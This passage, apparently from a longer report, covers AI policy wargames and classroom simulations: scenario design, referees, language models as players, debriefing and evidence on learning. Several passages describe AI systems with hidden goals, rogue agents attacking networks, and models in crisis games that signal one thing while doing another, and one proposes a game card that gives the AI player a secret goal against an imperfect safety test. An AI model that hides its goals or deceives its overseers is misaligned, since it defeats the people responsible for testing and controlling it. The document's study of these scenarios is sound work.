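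Protecting data centres requires much less trust than a treaty does. In the example, a government that protects its own sites removes its rival's reason to attack them, and it needs no promise from the rival. But protection doesn't slow the race, and might encourage the government to build faster. Players can discover that trade-off only if the game continues after the danger of attack has passed.

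Including two governments can also leave less room for disagreement within each one. With twelve players, each government has about six people, who need to agree quickly. The long disagreement inside the American committee in Two Moonshots might shrink to a minute's discussion before the team announces its move. Real governments would still have that disagreement, and a rival might try to exploit it.

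RAND rightly describes Breakwater's results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. An attack in such a game shows that one group, given its available moves and its beliefs about AGI, thought attacking was worthwhile. Repeating the game with a different penalty for coming second would show how much the group's choice depended on those beliefs.

### Playing the AI as well

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. According to its *About Us* page, the project has run the exercise more than 30 times, and players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

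Play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run a copy. Research on both sides is speeding up. The designers chose this moment because it was the last point in their published scenario that they considered anything like a robust prediction. They thought governments were unlikely to intervene much earlier and that no company's security would be good enough to keep China out.

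By then, it is too late for the easier agreements. The players can no longer agree to protect the model before anyone steals it, or agree to joint testing before anyone builds it. They can still negotiate, but each side already knows that the other has a powerful system and a reason to hurry. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that agreements came more easily when talks began early, so opening an exercise this late makes cooperation harder.

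Most sessions end with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In some, the governments pay too little attention and power passes to the leading company. The most advanced AI sometimes does what its makers intended and sometimes pursues other goals. AI Futures Project reports that cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. Its short list of outcomes includes no treaties. Some games may have produced them, but an agreement that stopped the race must have been uncommon if most games reached superintelligence.

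When a player acts for the AI, the others can question it, offer it something, or be fooled by it. In Robot Insurgency, the agents were silent, which left the committee asking for help in understanding the psychology of a rogue AI and how to communicate with it. A human player makes the problem of control vivid, but tends to bring human motives to the role, such as ambition or a wish to survive, and may copy the rebellious machines seen in films.

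An instructor could reduce this problem by having the AI player draw a sealed card. For example, seven of ten cards could tell the player to follow the company's instructions, and three could give the player a hidden goal. The company can run a safety test that detects a hidden goal 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance that it has a hidden goal falls from 30 per cent to about 15 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.82). The players must then decide whether 15 per cent is low enough while a rival is about to release its own system. They can also discuss whether both sides would accept the same test.

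### Do race games teach people to race?

Axios reports that even some people who think powerful AI can be safe worry that seeing its development as a race will push developers into dangerous choices. An exercise could reinforce the idea of a race in officials who will later make real decisions. After spending an afternoon as rivals under time pressure, they may come to see racing as how states normally behave.

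Before anyone makes a move, a scenario's premises can shape much of what players will learn. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Both sides believed that reaching AGI first would bring them immense power. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator declared that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The belief and the ruling may both be reasonable, but a player who comes away thinking that export controls nearly started a war is relying on the moderator's opinion.

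Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The team expects American policy on AGI to develop through crises, and thinks officials will cope better if they have thought about one beforehand. Mitre and Predd add in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that increasingly advanced AI will change economies and armies whether or not companies reach AGI soon. The Cyber Surprise scenario supports this, because a system that finds and repairs software flaws can alarm a rival without matching people at everything.

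The reply is convincing for plans that help in any crisis, such as backup power or a telephone line to Beijing, but less convincing for sabotage. Practising the theft of a Chinese model also prepares people to do it, and nobody in the exercise has to listen to the Chinese response. But the Robot Insurgency groups all eventually asked for cooperation, and some of RAND's own researchers have argued for restraint. Karl Mueller worked on both the Societal Warfare games and the strategy of making AI industries harder to attack. The charge fits some scenarios much better than others, and designers can partly answer it by giving the same players more than one scenario.

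A separate criticism is that these exercises spread their designers' forecasts. The clearest case is the AI Futures Project's exercise. The group says that more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. Because the exercise now starts from a point in that scenario, players' stories that resemble *AI 2027* add little support for it.

The AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in its scenario *AI 2027*, at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. In a November 2025 note, the team explains that it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, but that its median dates were somewhat later. According to the same page, the team did not aim for any particular ending, and it wrote a second, more hopeful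 one after finishing the first.

These answers are good for a reader, who can stop and check, but they help a player less. If forecasters gave 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year a smaller one, 2027 would be their most likely year and would still be wrong four times out of five. But in every session of the exercise, the superhuman programmer exists in April 2027, so a congressional staff member may remember the date and forget the uncertainty. The facilitator could let each group draw its starting year from a set of cards that matches the forecast, which would also keep the exercise from going out of date. RAND's Robot Insurgency has the same problem on a smaller scale because it is set in late 2025 and early 2026.

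### Adding the other side

For a session about coordination, the most useful change to RAND's format is probably adding a second room. Twelve players could form the American committee and another twelve the Chinese leadership, and both teams would face the Robot Insurgency attack. After the first turn, each team would send the other a public statement and a private message, and the facilitators would carry every decision into the second turn. Before exchanging requests, each team would list three things it wanted from the other and predict which of them the other would accept. Comparing the predictions with the real answers would show the players how well they had understood the other side. An instructor could use those answers directly to prepare students for the test on the incident channel.

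Americans who play China in a crisis exercise may assume that Chinese leaders reason as American leaders do, an error that intelligence analysts call mirror imaging. Including specialists on China can correct some of this error, and games between officials of the two countries would correct more, though organisers will rarely be able to arrange them.

Some designers may want to give the empty role to an AI system, but it would be safer to have the AI propose possible Chinese replies and let a specialist choose among them. In George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI played a National Security Council. It offered a wide range of responses, including some that the human decision-makers would have adopted if they had thought of them, but it also ignored specific questions. Newer systems are much better and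 may no longer do this, but an AI speaking for Beijing could still answer every question fluently and be wrong.

A third table could represent countries without advanced AI. The attacks in Robot Insurgency are worldwide, so these countries would also be fighting the agents, and both great powers would need their help to isolate infected networks. That gives their players bargaining power, which the designers of Intelligence Rising struggled to provide. A country asked to disconnect its hospitals or banks could demand money, equipment or a place in the inspections before it agreed. The American and Chinese players would then have to agree on a joint offer, and each would learn how much the other expected it to contribute.

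## Running the session and the debrief

The crisis exercise with two rival governments and a third table of countries without advanced AI would suit about 24 players and need a facilitator, two assistants and about four hours. What players learn depends partly on practical choices, such as who rules on disputed moves and how much time is left for discussion afterwards.

### Recruiting, casting and briefing

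A compulsory class brings a wider range of opinions than a call for volunteers. Some volunteers also don't show up, as happened at Emory's World Game, so a designer should write roles that can be combined when players are missing.

With full attendance, nine players form the American government, nine form the Chinese one, and six play three smaller countries in pairs. Each government has a leader, an envoy, a recorder and three ministries of two players each (security, economy and technology). The ministries get different private aims, so a government has to settle its internal disagreements before it can bargain. The facilitator can assign most roles at random, which separates friends, but might deliberately make the most talkative player a recorder.

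The briefing should concentrate on the aim and the rules. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports that Wallace and colleagues questioned 16 practitioners of crisis exercises over three rounds and got agreement on 29 of 40 features. The practitioners prioritized clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing, and did not consider realism essential. Epstein helped run the survey, which collected opinions and did not test them. A facilitator can therefore keep the scene-setting short and spend the time on a practice move on a harmless topic. It also helps to name the subject without announcing the expected lesson, because players who know the lesson tend to act it out.

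### A four-hour timetable

| Start | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **0:00** | 25 | Briefing and one practice move |
| **0:25** | 15 | Teams read their papers, and each ministry writes down its aims |
| **0:40** | 40 | Round 1: the attack, with nobody yet identified |
| **1:20** | 40 | Round 2: a week later, when both governments know that AI agents are responsible |
| **2:00** | 10 | Break |
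| **2:10** | 40 | Round 3: the governments negotiate rules for the next incident |
| **2:50** | 10 | Players leave their roles and write alone |
| **3:00** | 50 | Debrief |
| **3:50** | 10 | Spare time |

Each round allows 10 minutes for planning, 15 for talks between tables, 5 for writing down two actions per table, and 10 for the rulings and the news that follows from them. If play overruns, the facilitator should shorten the third round and keep the full hour for writing and discussion. Some explanation can come before that hour. *Design of an Impulse-Debriefing-Spiral for Simulation Game Facilitation* (Schwägele, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) describes briefing, play and debriefing as a sequence with feedback loops, and a five-minute discussion after the first round is enough to find out who has misunderstood the rules.

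Each order sheet needs three lines: the action, the reason for it, and what the team expects the other government to do. The referee adds the ruling and a sentence explaining it. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, thinks the reasoning behind decisions is more worth keeping than the decisions themselves. The prediction matters most in a session about seeing the other side's position, because by the end everyone can compare each government's six predictions with what happened.

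### Who decides whether a move works

In the 1820s, umpires of the early war game Kriegsspiel resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many used their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow. The US Naval War College's handbook calls the first method rigid and the second free. It also describes a semi-rigid method, in which rules give a result that the lead referee may change.

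On a panel of referees, each member privately writes down the chance of success, all reveal their numbers at once, and the panel uses the median. If five members write 10, 60, 60, 70 and 70 per cent, the median is 60, and the member who wrote 10 could not have lowered it by writing zero.

In a matrix game, a player says what their side does and why it should work, other players give reasons why it would fail, and an umpire or dice decide the outcome. Suppose a Chinese envoy claims a 60 per cent chance that Washington will accept Beijing's logs as proof of an accident. Under the rule in the game that Epstein studied, the envoy would need 9 or more on a 20-sided die. Three reasons in favour and one against add 2 to the roll, so a 7 is enough and the chance rises to 70 per cent. In that game, each move came with its own list of reasons for and against. Players claimed an average chance of about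 59 per cent, and the rule raised it to 74. Letting opponents write the reasons against would correct some of this inflation.

With three tables and two actions each, the referees have six moves to resolve in a round. The times below are rough estimates.

| Method | Time for six moves | Consistency | How bias gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules and dice** | 3 minutes | The same move always has the same odds | Through the person who wrote the rules |
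| **Facilitator's judgement** | 5 to 10 minutes | Depends on one person's memory and attention | Through that person's beliefs about AI and hopes for the ending |
| **Panel of referees** | 10 to 15 minutes | One eccentric member changes little | Through a background that all members share |
| **Matrix game** | 20 to 30 minutes | Varies with who is in the room | Through the advantage of fluent speakers |

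There isn't time to argue over all six moves. A sensible compromise is to let fixed rules set the odds, allow the facilitator to adjust them slightly with a written reason, and hold a full argument over one contested move in each round. All three tables can then estimate the odds of that move, and the median is used. If the Americans say 80 per cent and the Chinese 20, the estimate from the smaller countries' table decides the odds. Both governments then have a reason to court the smaller countries, though those players may also use their estimates to reward a friend.

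### Language models as referees

Snow Globe is an open-source system that uses language models to run games in which players may write any action they like. It comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes how one model, the control, collects every player's plan and writes a single story of what happens next. Adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events that no leader had ordered, such as riots. When the stories were poor, it was usually because they repeated earlier rounds or included plans that no player had made. Invented plans would be awkward in a class, because a student might have to defend a decision that the model had made up.

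Epstein measured how consistent such referees are. He took 378 actions from nine runs of a game about the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He kept every die roll the same and changed only who set the odds, using Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Running a model a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could only adjust odds that came from fixed rules, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the odds by its own judgement. Over the 18 rulings of the four-hour session, that would mean about one changed outcome at most with fixed rules and two or three without them.

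A facilitator who checks only how often moves succeed can miss these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the fixed rules had given, but the number of successful actions rose by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. In 1,511 individual rulings, no panel member answered that it was not sure, although it could have.

Epstein's preprint covers one game from his own organisation, with scripted players. No human referees ruled on the same moves, so human facilitators may contradict themselves just as often. The results don't show which rulings were right, but they support giving any model that referees a rule to start from.

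### Language models as players

The most thorough comparison of language models with experts used models that are now old. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security specialists, in 48 teams, advise an American president during a clash near Taiwan. They then had OpenAI's models simulate teams in the same game, which had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated team discussions had a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

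Hogan and Brennen did find an effect of character. In their game, two fictional countries disputed a province, and each pairing of leaders played 20 times. War broke out once between two doves, 4 times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. The designers had told the doves to avoid war "at all costs" and the hawks to pursue their aims even by starting one. The models may therefore have been following instructions about goals, which is easier than working out how a person with a certain temperament would act in a group.

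Newer models have not clearly done better. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six of them the briefings and menus of options that student groups had used in four crisis simulations. The models' choices matched the students' 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices between a sixth and a third of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

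The set-up may explain some of the drop, because the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while each model had to decide for every country, in both rounds, in one answer. The drop would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often two groups of students agree with each other. Some studies have no human players, including *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight models in a bargaining game over Greenland.

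Solopova and colleagues also found that the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, and rarely reasoned like adversaries. But they say that models in the nuclear crisis games of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) signalled one thing and did another. How a model plays seems to depend heavily on the game and the prompt, so students learn little about Beijing from an AI that plays it as agreeable.

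### What the players lose

Hogan and Brennen say the main benefit of human play is that it educates the players, and that benefit is lost when AI models play every role. AI-only play is still useful for rehearsal. Their simulation of HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents, took less than a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small human group. A designer could run the crisis exercise many times before class to find out whether one side always wins.

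When an AI model plays just one of the roles, the debrief suffers most. If a person plays the Chinese envoy, a player the envoy deceived can ask why, and may learn something uncomfortable about how the American offer sounded. A model will also give a fluent reason, but nobody can tell whether that reason had anything to do with its decision. An official who spends the afternoon bargaining with a model also misses the chance to build trust with another official.

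AI assistants are a harder case, because the humans still make the decisions. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a game that the agency and In-Q-Tel ran in April 2025. Six people responded to a geopolitical crisis with assistants whose temperaments they had picked from a list, such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Strategist. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. These figures probably come from four answers, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The team that ran the game had also built or sponsored the system, and nobody played without an assistant for comparison.

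A student learning to predict Beijing's reply has to practise making the prediction, and an AI assistant can easily do that for them, whereas an intelligence officer can use an extra option from any source. An instructor could let players use assistants to look up facts and draft text, but have them write their predictions without help. Similarly, a human referee can decide what happens and let a model write the news reports, which gives the facilitator time to walk around and listen.

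### From the game to the world

Linda Lederman, a communication scholar, described three phases of debriefing in 1992. eCampusOntario's *Debriefing Model Examples* (2022) lists them as reflection and analysis, "intensification and personalization", and generalisation and application. Players go over what happened, consider what it meant to each of them, and apply it beyond the game. Fanning and Gaba's model, from medical training, moves from description to analysis to application. Another model begins with "defusing", or letting strong feelings out. A facilitator can start with events and feelings, then discuss causes, then make connections to the real world.

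After the game in the four-hour session, players first spend ten minutes writing down what surprised them and one decision they would change, so that the first confident speaker doesn't set everyone's account of the game. Each table then tells its story in about five minutes, and the facilitator reads out the secret orders. Players may be angry at this point, and they should speak as themselves, saying "I felt cheated" rather than "China cheated".

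The facilitator spends the next 15 minutes on one turning point. Suppose China refused in the second round to hand over its agents' logs, and the Americans took this as a sign of guilt. The Chinese order sheet might show that the security ministry feared the logs would expose weak points in its own networks. The facilitator can then ask what would have changed the decision, perhaps a neutral inspector who saw only part of the logs. The facilitator can also compare each side's written predictions with what the other side did.

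The debrief should also cover luck. Epstein found that one of his game's published conclusions rested on only 15 of the 378 rulings, and rerunning any of the models changed how often it appeared. A conclusion that rested on 190 rulings barely changed. If a treaty in class collapsed on a single roll at even odds, players should hear that it could just as easily have survived.

Players spend the last 20 minutes comparing the game with the real world. They can set their rules for the incident channel beside what Washington and Beijing have agreed, and look for questions that both left open, such as what counts as an incident. They should also question the game itself. Times Higher Education's *A game-making workshop to bring complex systems to life* (2026) suggests asking whose perspectives are missing and what the rules assume about human behaviour. These questions were written for people who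 had just made their own games, but they work equally well for players. In this exercise, somebody ought to notice that no table represents the companies that built the agents.

### Does the debrief make a difference?

In *Serious Games, Debriefing, and Simulation/Gaming as a Discipline*, Crookall (2010) calls debriefing vital for learning. In a later practical guide, Crookall describes it as the most important part of a simulation and quotes Willy Kriz's view that a simulation without adequate debriefing is "ineffective and even unethical".

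One trial gives these claims much less support than one would expect. Feinberg (2003), in *Debriefing in Simulation Games*, randomly assigned 238 economics students at public high schools in the US state of Georgia, who played a game about monetary policy, to a spoken debrief, a written one, both, or none. Feinberg tested their knowledge and interest straight afterwards and again later. Students who had a debrief did better than those who had none, but the effects were typically small and most were not statistically significant.

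The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the four groups were equal, each had about 60 students, and comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. None of the average gains in the World Climate survey were that large. Feinberg's students were also using the game to apply ideas rather than discover them, so a debrief may have had less to add. Still, he judged the earlier studies that favoured debriefing too few and too contradictory to support a general claim.

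Kriz's word "ineffective" therefore goes beyond this evidence. "Unethical" is easier to defend, because it does not depend on test scores. Someone who has lied to a friend for three hours on a government's behalf should have a chance to explain it before going home. A debrief can also correct a false lesson, such as mistaking the worthless gift of resources at Emory for generosity. A test on monetary policy would not detect that benefit. Feinberg's results give no strong reason to prefer a spoken debrief to a written one, so an instructor who runs out of time can reasonably collect written answers and discuss them at the next class.

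### How sessions go wrong

| Failure | Signs | What the facilitator can do |
|---|---|---|
| **One player dominates** | All the orders are in one person's words, and the others glance at that person before answering | Have each ministry write its advice before the leader decides |
| **Caricature replaces the role** | Players put on accents or make threats that no official would make, and cannot say what a refusal gains them | Return the order and ask which ministry wants it, and why |
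| **Winning displaces the lesson** | Players keep asking about the score and sign treaties in order to break them | Hide which round is last, and score each team against a fixed standard |
| **The facilitator steers** | Close rulings keep favouring one ending, and players try to guess what the facilitator wants | Let someone else rule, and write down the odds before anyone rolls |

Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* shows how easily the wish to win takes over. The writer came second in The Great Panic, a game about a zombie epidemic with an AI referee, and says he signed up because he wanted to win. Playing the United States, he offered South-East Asian countries a joint taskforce against the outbreak, with the stated goal of permanently increasing American influence near China. He also held out for control over Russian scientists' travel, and two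 rounds of talks about a shared laboratory ended without agreement. He had his president go on a podcast to mock an influencer. Some of these moves were clever, and real governments do exploit emergencies, but a class learning about cooperation would need to discuss what was lost through the rivalry. Players competing for a top place have little reason to raise that themselves.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that steering is the hardest failure to see from inside. Downes-Martin argues that whoever rules on the moves is a game's dominant player, not a neutral controller, and that analysts should study that person's behaviour like anyone else's. To make this possible, the facilitator can write down the ending they expect or hope for and give it to an assistant in a sealed envelope before play starts. Afterwards the assistant checks whether each ruling that changed the odds favoured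 that ending. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least nine out of ten would favour it in only about one session in a hundred. The facilitator may have had a good reason each time, so the assistant should then read out the written explanations for the players to judge.

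## Measuring what players learned

Most organisers rely only on a debrief to measure learning, which shows what players think happened to them. Players usually report that they learned a lot, as the students at Beaver College did after the World Game. Finding out whether they are right requires testing them and comparing the results with what they would have learned without the game.

### Six designs and their errors

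| What the evaluator does | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| **Collects comments after play** | Players may confuse enjoying the game with learning from it |
| **Asks players afterwards to recall their earlier views** | Players may remember a worse starting point than they had |
| **Tests players before and after** | Something other than the game may have caused the change |
| **Tests a comparison class as well** | The two classes may have differed from the start |
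| **Assigns whole sessions at random to the game or a lesson** | Chance matters a great deal if there are few sessions, and the gain may fade |
| **Adds a delayed test** | Some players will be missing, and answers on a test may not carry over to life outside |

Raymond and Usherwood (2013), in *Assessment in Simulations*, give several reasons to distrust players' comments. People are poor judges of how an experience has affected them. Once they know how a game ended, they look for causes that fit the ending, and they tend to notice whatever confirms what they already believed. Steck, Buonnano and Eagles, quoted in the same paper, also found that students from the same school tended to share an opinion of a simulation, so thirty enthusiastic comments from one school may not be thirty independent opinions.

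Asking people to recall their earlier views lets them judge their past and present selves by the same standard. Someone who has never negotiated may rate herself a good negotiator before a game, then discover how hard it is and give herself a lower score afterwards. Those two surveys would record a loss, although she now understands the skill better. Rating both her past and present self at the end can avoid this, but she also knows that the organisers hope for improvement, and she can make it appear by lowering the score she gives her past self.

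Cogent Evaluation's *Student to World* used this method on an online exchange course for pupils in seven countries. Of the 1,216 pupils who started, 327 finished and 110 (9 per cent) answered the survey. The pupils who finished probably liked the course more than those who left. The summary reports a statistically significant effect on pupils' empathy and readiness to act, but in the detailed results neither change was significant for the whole group. Two tables also give different sizes for the same change in readiness to act, 0.058 and 0.187.

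Testing players before and after a game avoids relying on their memory, but the change in scores can also reflect other things that happened in between. Clark and Scherpereel (2023), in *Do Political Science Simulations Promote Knowledge, Engagement, Skills, and Empathy?*, gave students ten true-or-false questions about the European Union at the start and end of a semester. Eleven of the students neither took a course on the EU nor joined a simulation of it, yet their average rose from 4.82, about what guessing would produce, to 6.45. They may have followed the news, looked up the answers or been lucky, since eleven is a small number. The players in the simulation gained less, going from 6.35 to 7.32.

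A comparison class helps if it resembles the class that plays. *Bureaucratic Politics and Decision Making Under Uncertainty in a National Security Crisis* (Biziouras, 2013) used two sections of a US Naval Academy course with the same instructor, which removes differences between teachers. Students who choose the section with a game may still be more motivated than the others, and an evaluator can adjust for their first test scores but not for unmeasured motivation. Random assignment addresses this because it doesn't depend on students' motivation. Randomly assigning whole sessions also keeps players and non-players apart during the teaching.

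Clark and Scherpereel tested their players within two weeks of the simulation. They note that the benefits may take time to appear, so a later test could reveal gains as well as losses. Evaluators would have to reach the same players again, including those who did not enjoy the simulation.

### Ten sessions are not 300 people

Suppose an evaluator runs ten sessions of 30 players, five with the game and five with an ordinary lesson. The usual formulas for judging a result assume that the 300 people are independent of each other, but people in one session share a facilitator and a story. If a treaty collapses in one room, that can affect what all 30 people there learn.

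The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions. At 0, two players from the same session are no more alike than two strangers, and at 1 everyone in a session gets the same score. The design effect then shows how much the sample shrinks:

design effect = 1 + (players per session − 1) × intraclass correlation

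With 30 players and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 300 people therefore provide about as much information as 77 independent ones (300 ÷ 3.9), or about 38 on each side of the comparison.

Evaluators usually want a trial with a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect and only a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, the smallest effect such a trial can reliably detect is roughly 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people per group) in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. With 38 people per group, that comes to 0.64. If all 300 had been independent, it would have been 0.32. The formula gives a slightly low figure because the evaluator has only ten sessions from which to estimate how much sessions vary. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 0.73. The largest average gain in the World Climate survey was 0.38, so a trial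 of this size would probably miss an effect that large.

Adding players to each session hardly improves a trial's sensitivity, while adding sessions improves it much more. If the outcomes of players in the same session have a correlation of 0.1, ten sessions can never give more information than 100 independent participants (10 ÷ 0.1), even with a thousand players in each. Splitting 300 people into twenty sessions of 15 gives an effective sample of 125, enough to detect an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations.

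The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.02 the 300 players would be equivalent to 190 independent players, and at 0.3 to only 31. Negotiation games may well be towards the high end, since so much depends on what one group happens to do. Clark and Scherpereel found that their results on interest in the EU looked better when they left out the 2018 simulation, which suggests that one unsuccessful event had pulled down the average across several years. Leaving out a bad year doesn't solve the problem, though, because an unusually good year could have raised the average in the same way. *Do Classroom Simulations Really Help Students Learn and Engage?*, which also covered Model United Nations, drew on five courses and two clubs, so for this purpose its sample is seven groups, however many students filled in the forms.

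### Knowledge

In 2015, Baranowski and Weir reviewed the research on political science simulations. They distinguished three aims (learning, engagement, and changing attitudes or raising awareness) and considered only evidence of learning that researchers could measure objectively. According to Clark and Scherpereel, they did this because students may change their attitudes without learning much. Baranowski and Weir preferred to test students before and after play, which is sound as long as a comparison group takes the same tests.

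The best-known comparison in international relations is Krain and Lantis's 2006 study of the Global Problems Summit, a role-play about international negotiation. Raymond and Usherwood report that the role-play and traditional lectures with discussion both significantly improved students' learning, regardless of instructor or issue. Clark and Scherpereel describe the gains in factual knowledge as roughly equal.

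Their own study had a similar result. Each November about 150 undergraduates meet in Washington for three days to play European politicians, after spending much of the semester researching the people they will play. Over four years, 104 players from six institutions answered the surveys, and 86 of them were also taking a course on the EU. The table compares all the players with 35 students who took such a course without the simulation. Knowledge is scored out of ten, and students rated their own skills out of five. In the other rows, higher numbers mean more interest or more frequent discussion.

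| | Simulation players | Course only |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the EU** | 6.35 → 7.32 | 6.11 → 7.34 |
| **Interest in the EU** | 3.19 → 3.13 | 3.23 → 3.06 |
| **Interest in politics** | 3.57 → 3.59 | 3.54 → 3.49 |
| **Discussing international news** | 2.19 → 2.34 | 2.26 → 2.20 |
| **Public speaking (own rating)** | 3.65 → 3.64 | 3.38 → 3.59 |
| **Leadership (own rating)** | 3.96 → 3.99 | 3.91 → 3.86 |
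| **Negotiation (own rating)** | 3.63 → 3.76 | 3.60 → 3.89 |

The players gained about one point in knowledge, and the other students gained slightly more. But the test may have been unfair to simulations. One question was whether the European Parliament initiates all EU legislation, which a student can learn from a single slide. A simulation should be better at teaching why a compromise failed, which the test didn't cover.

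The American political scientist Chad Raymond has tested several role-plays in his own courses. *The Use of a Middle East Crisis Simulation* (Raymond and Sorensen, 2008) describes a November 2006 exercise in which 66 undergraduates played cabinet officials from six countries in the region. *Outsourcing Learning* (Raymond, 2015) describes what is almost certainly the same exercise. It took a great deal of time and effort, and the players' exam scores were not significantly better than those of students who had lectures and ordinary assignments. In 2009 Raymond tried a simulation of Europe in 1914, and scores were no higher than in the 2008 class, which had no simulation. Scores rose when he repeated it in 2011 but stayed below those of 2008. Because the students and some of the readings also changed from year to year, these comparisons could miss a modest benefit.

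Other results are mixed. Raymond and Usherwood cite two studies of American government courses, by Frederking and by Baranowski, in which students who took part in simulations improved their exam scores significantly. Powner and Allendoerfer found that students did better on multiple-choice questions after a short role-play than after a discussion, but not better overall. On this evidence, a political simulation probably teaches about as many facts as a good ordinary course, though either may have a small advantage.

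Games in other subjects seem to do better. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 randomised trials of digital games about health, with 8,764 participants. In the 27 trials that could be combined on knowledge, players scored 0.66 standard deviations higher than non-players. Games played in a single session had a smaller effect, 0.43. But some trials compared the game with no teaching at all, which makes the advantage over a good lesson look larger than it is. Results also varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large loss (minus 0.97) to a very large gain (2.29).

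Small trials can make games look more effective than they are. *Do games work?* combined ten studies of games that teach doctors and other health workers to reason about patients, and found an average effect of 1.1. The smallest study had 35 participants and an effect of 2.45, while the largest had 168 and an effect of 0.43. Researchers are more likely to publish a small study if its result is striking, so the average is probably too high. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Gamified Clinical Skill* reports an effect of 0.84 for serious games in nursing, which may also be too high because it comes from four studies with 135 people in total.

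The measured benefit of a game depends heavily on the instruction it is compared with. Traci Sitzmann's 2011 review of computer simulation games in workplace and university training found that trainees who played generally learned more than those who did not, but less than those whose ordinary instruction kept them active. A game is therefore unlikely to add much to the knowledge of students who already argue over cases in class.

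### Interest

Teachers often choose simulations because they expect students to care more about the subject afterwards. In earlier work, Clark and Scherpereel had found a much larger rise in engagement among simulation players, but in the later surveys, interest in the EU and in politics did not change significantly among either players or students who took only the course. Players did talk about international news with friends and family slightly more often, while the other students did so slightly less, but the change among players was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

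Raymond's experience suggests that interest depends on the game. Students told him that the Middle East exercise was useful, yet those who took part gave his teaching lower ratings. With Statecraft, a commercial online simulation in which teams run fictional countries, ratings of how well his teaching and materials helped students were 20 to 40 per cent higher than in his 2008 class. Only 13 of the 22 students in that class had filled in the form, so a few disappointed students could have affected the comparison. Students in the Statecraft classes played mostly online and heard fewer lectures, and their grades were no lower. Statecraft also cut the time he spent preparing classes, which is a practical reason to use a simulation even if students learn no more from it.

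Some students dislike competition or role-playing. Raymond and Usherwood note that unclear expectations and a sense that the teacher has lost control can also discourage students. An unchanged average may therefore hide that some students became keener while others gave up.

### Skill and confidence

Most studies that claim to measure skill ask students how good they think they are, which measures confidence. Confidence and skill can change independently. In the EU study, players' ratings of their own public speaking did not change over a semester that ended with three days of speeches and bargaining. Students who took only the course rated their negotiating more highly by the end, although they had probably done less of it than the players.

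*Exploring the Impacts of Educational Simulations* (Kensicki, Harlow and colleagues, 2022) found larger changes among school and college students at two Model G20 summits, events much like Model United Nations, in Boston and in Cambridge, England. Over a week, students from several countries played heads of government and ministers. Of 119 students, 88 agreed to take part in the study and completed two surveys, the second on the last day of the summit.

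| Own rating out of five | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Public speaking** | 3.23 | 3.74 |
| **Communicating across cultures** | 3.70 | 4.05 |
| **Leadership** | 3.56 | 3.80 |
| **Solving problems creatively** | 3.65 | 3.81 |
| **Teamwork** | 4.06 | 3.86 |

The first three gains were statistically significant, but the last two changes were not. The fall in teamwork may be the most informative result. Students arrived confident in their teamwork and then had to agree on a joint text with strangers, so some may have found out how hard that is.

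Kensicki and colleagues also say in their summary that the summits improved students' belief in their ability to succeed, but in their detailed results they call the evidence inconclusive, since only 2 of 13 statements showed a significant rise across the whole group. Many of the students came from elite private schools and had little room to rise. The study had no comparison group, and two of its authors worked for Knovva Academy, which runs the summits. There is some reason to think that a week of speeches makes students more confident speakers, but nobody listened to them speak before and after. The results apply only loosely to Model United Nations, because its school events tend to be shorter, more competitive and less international.

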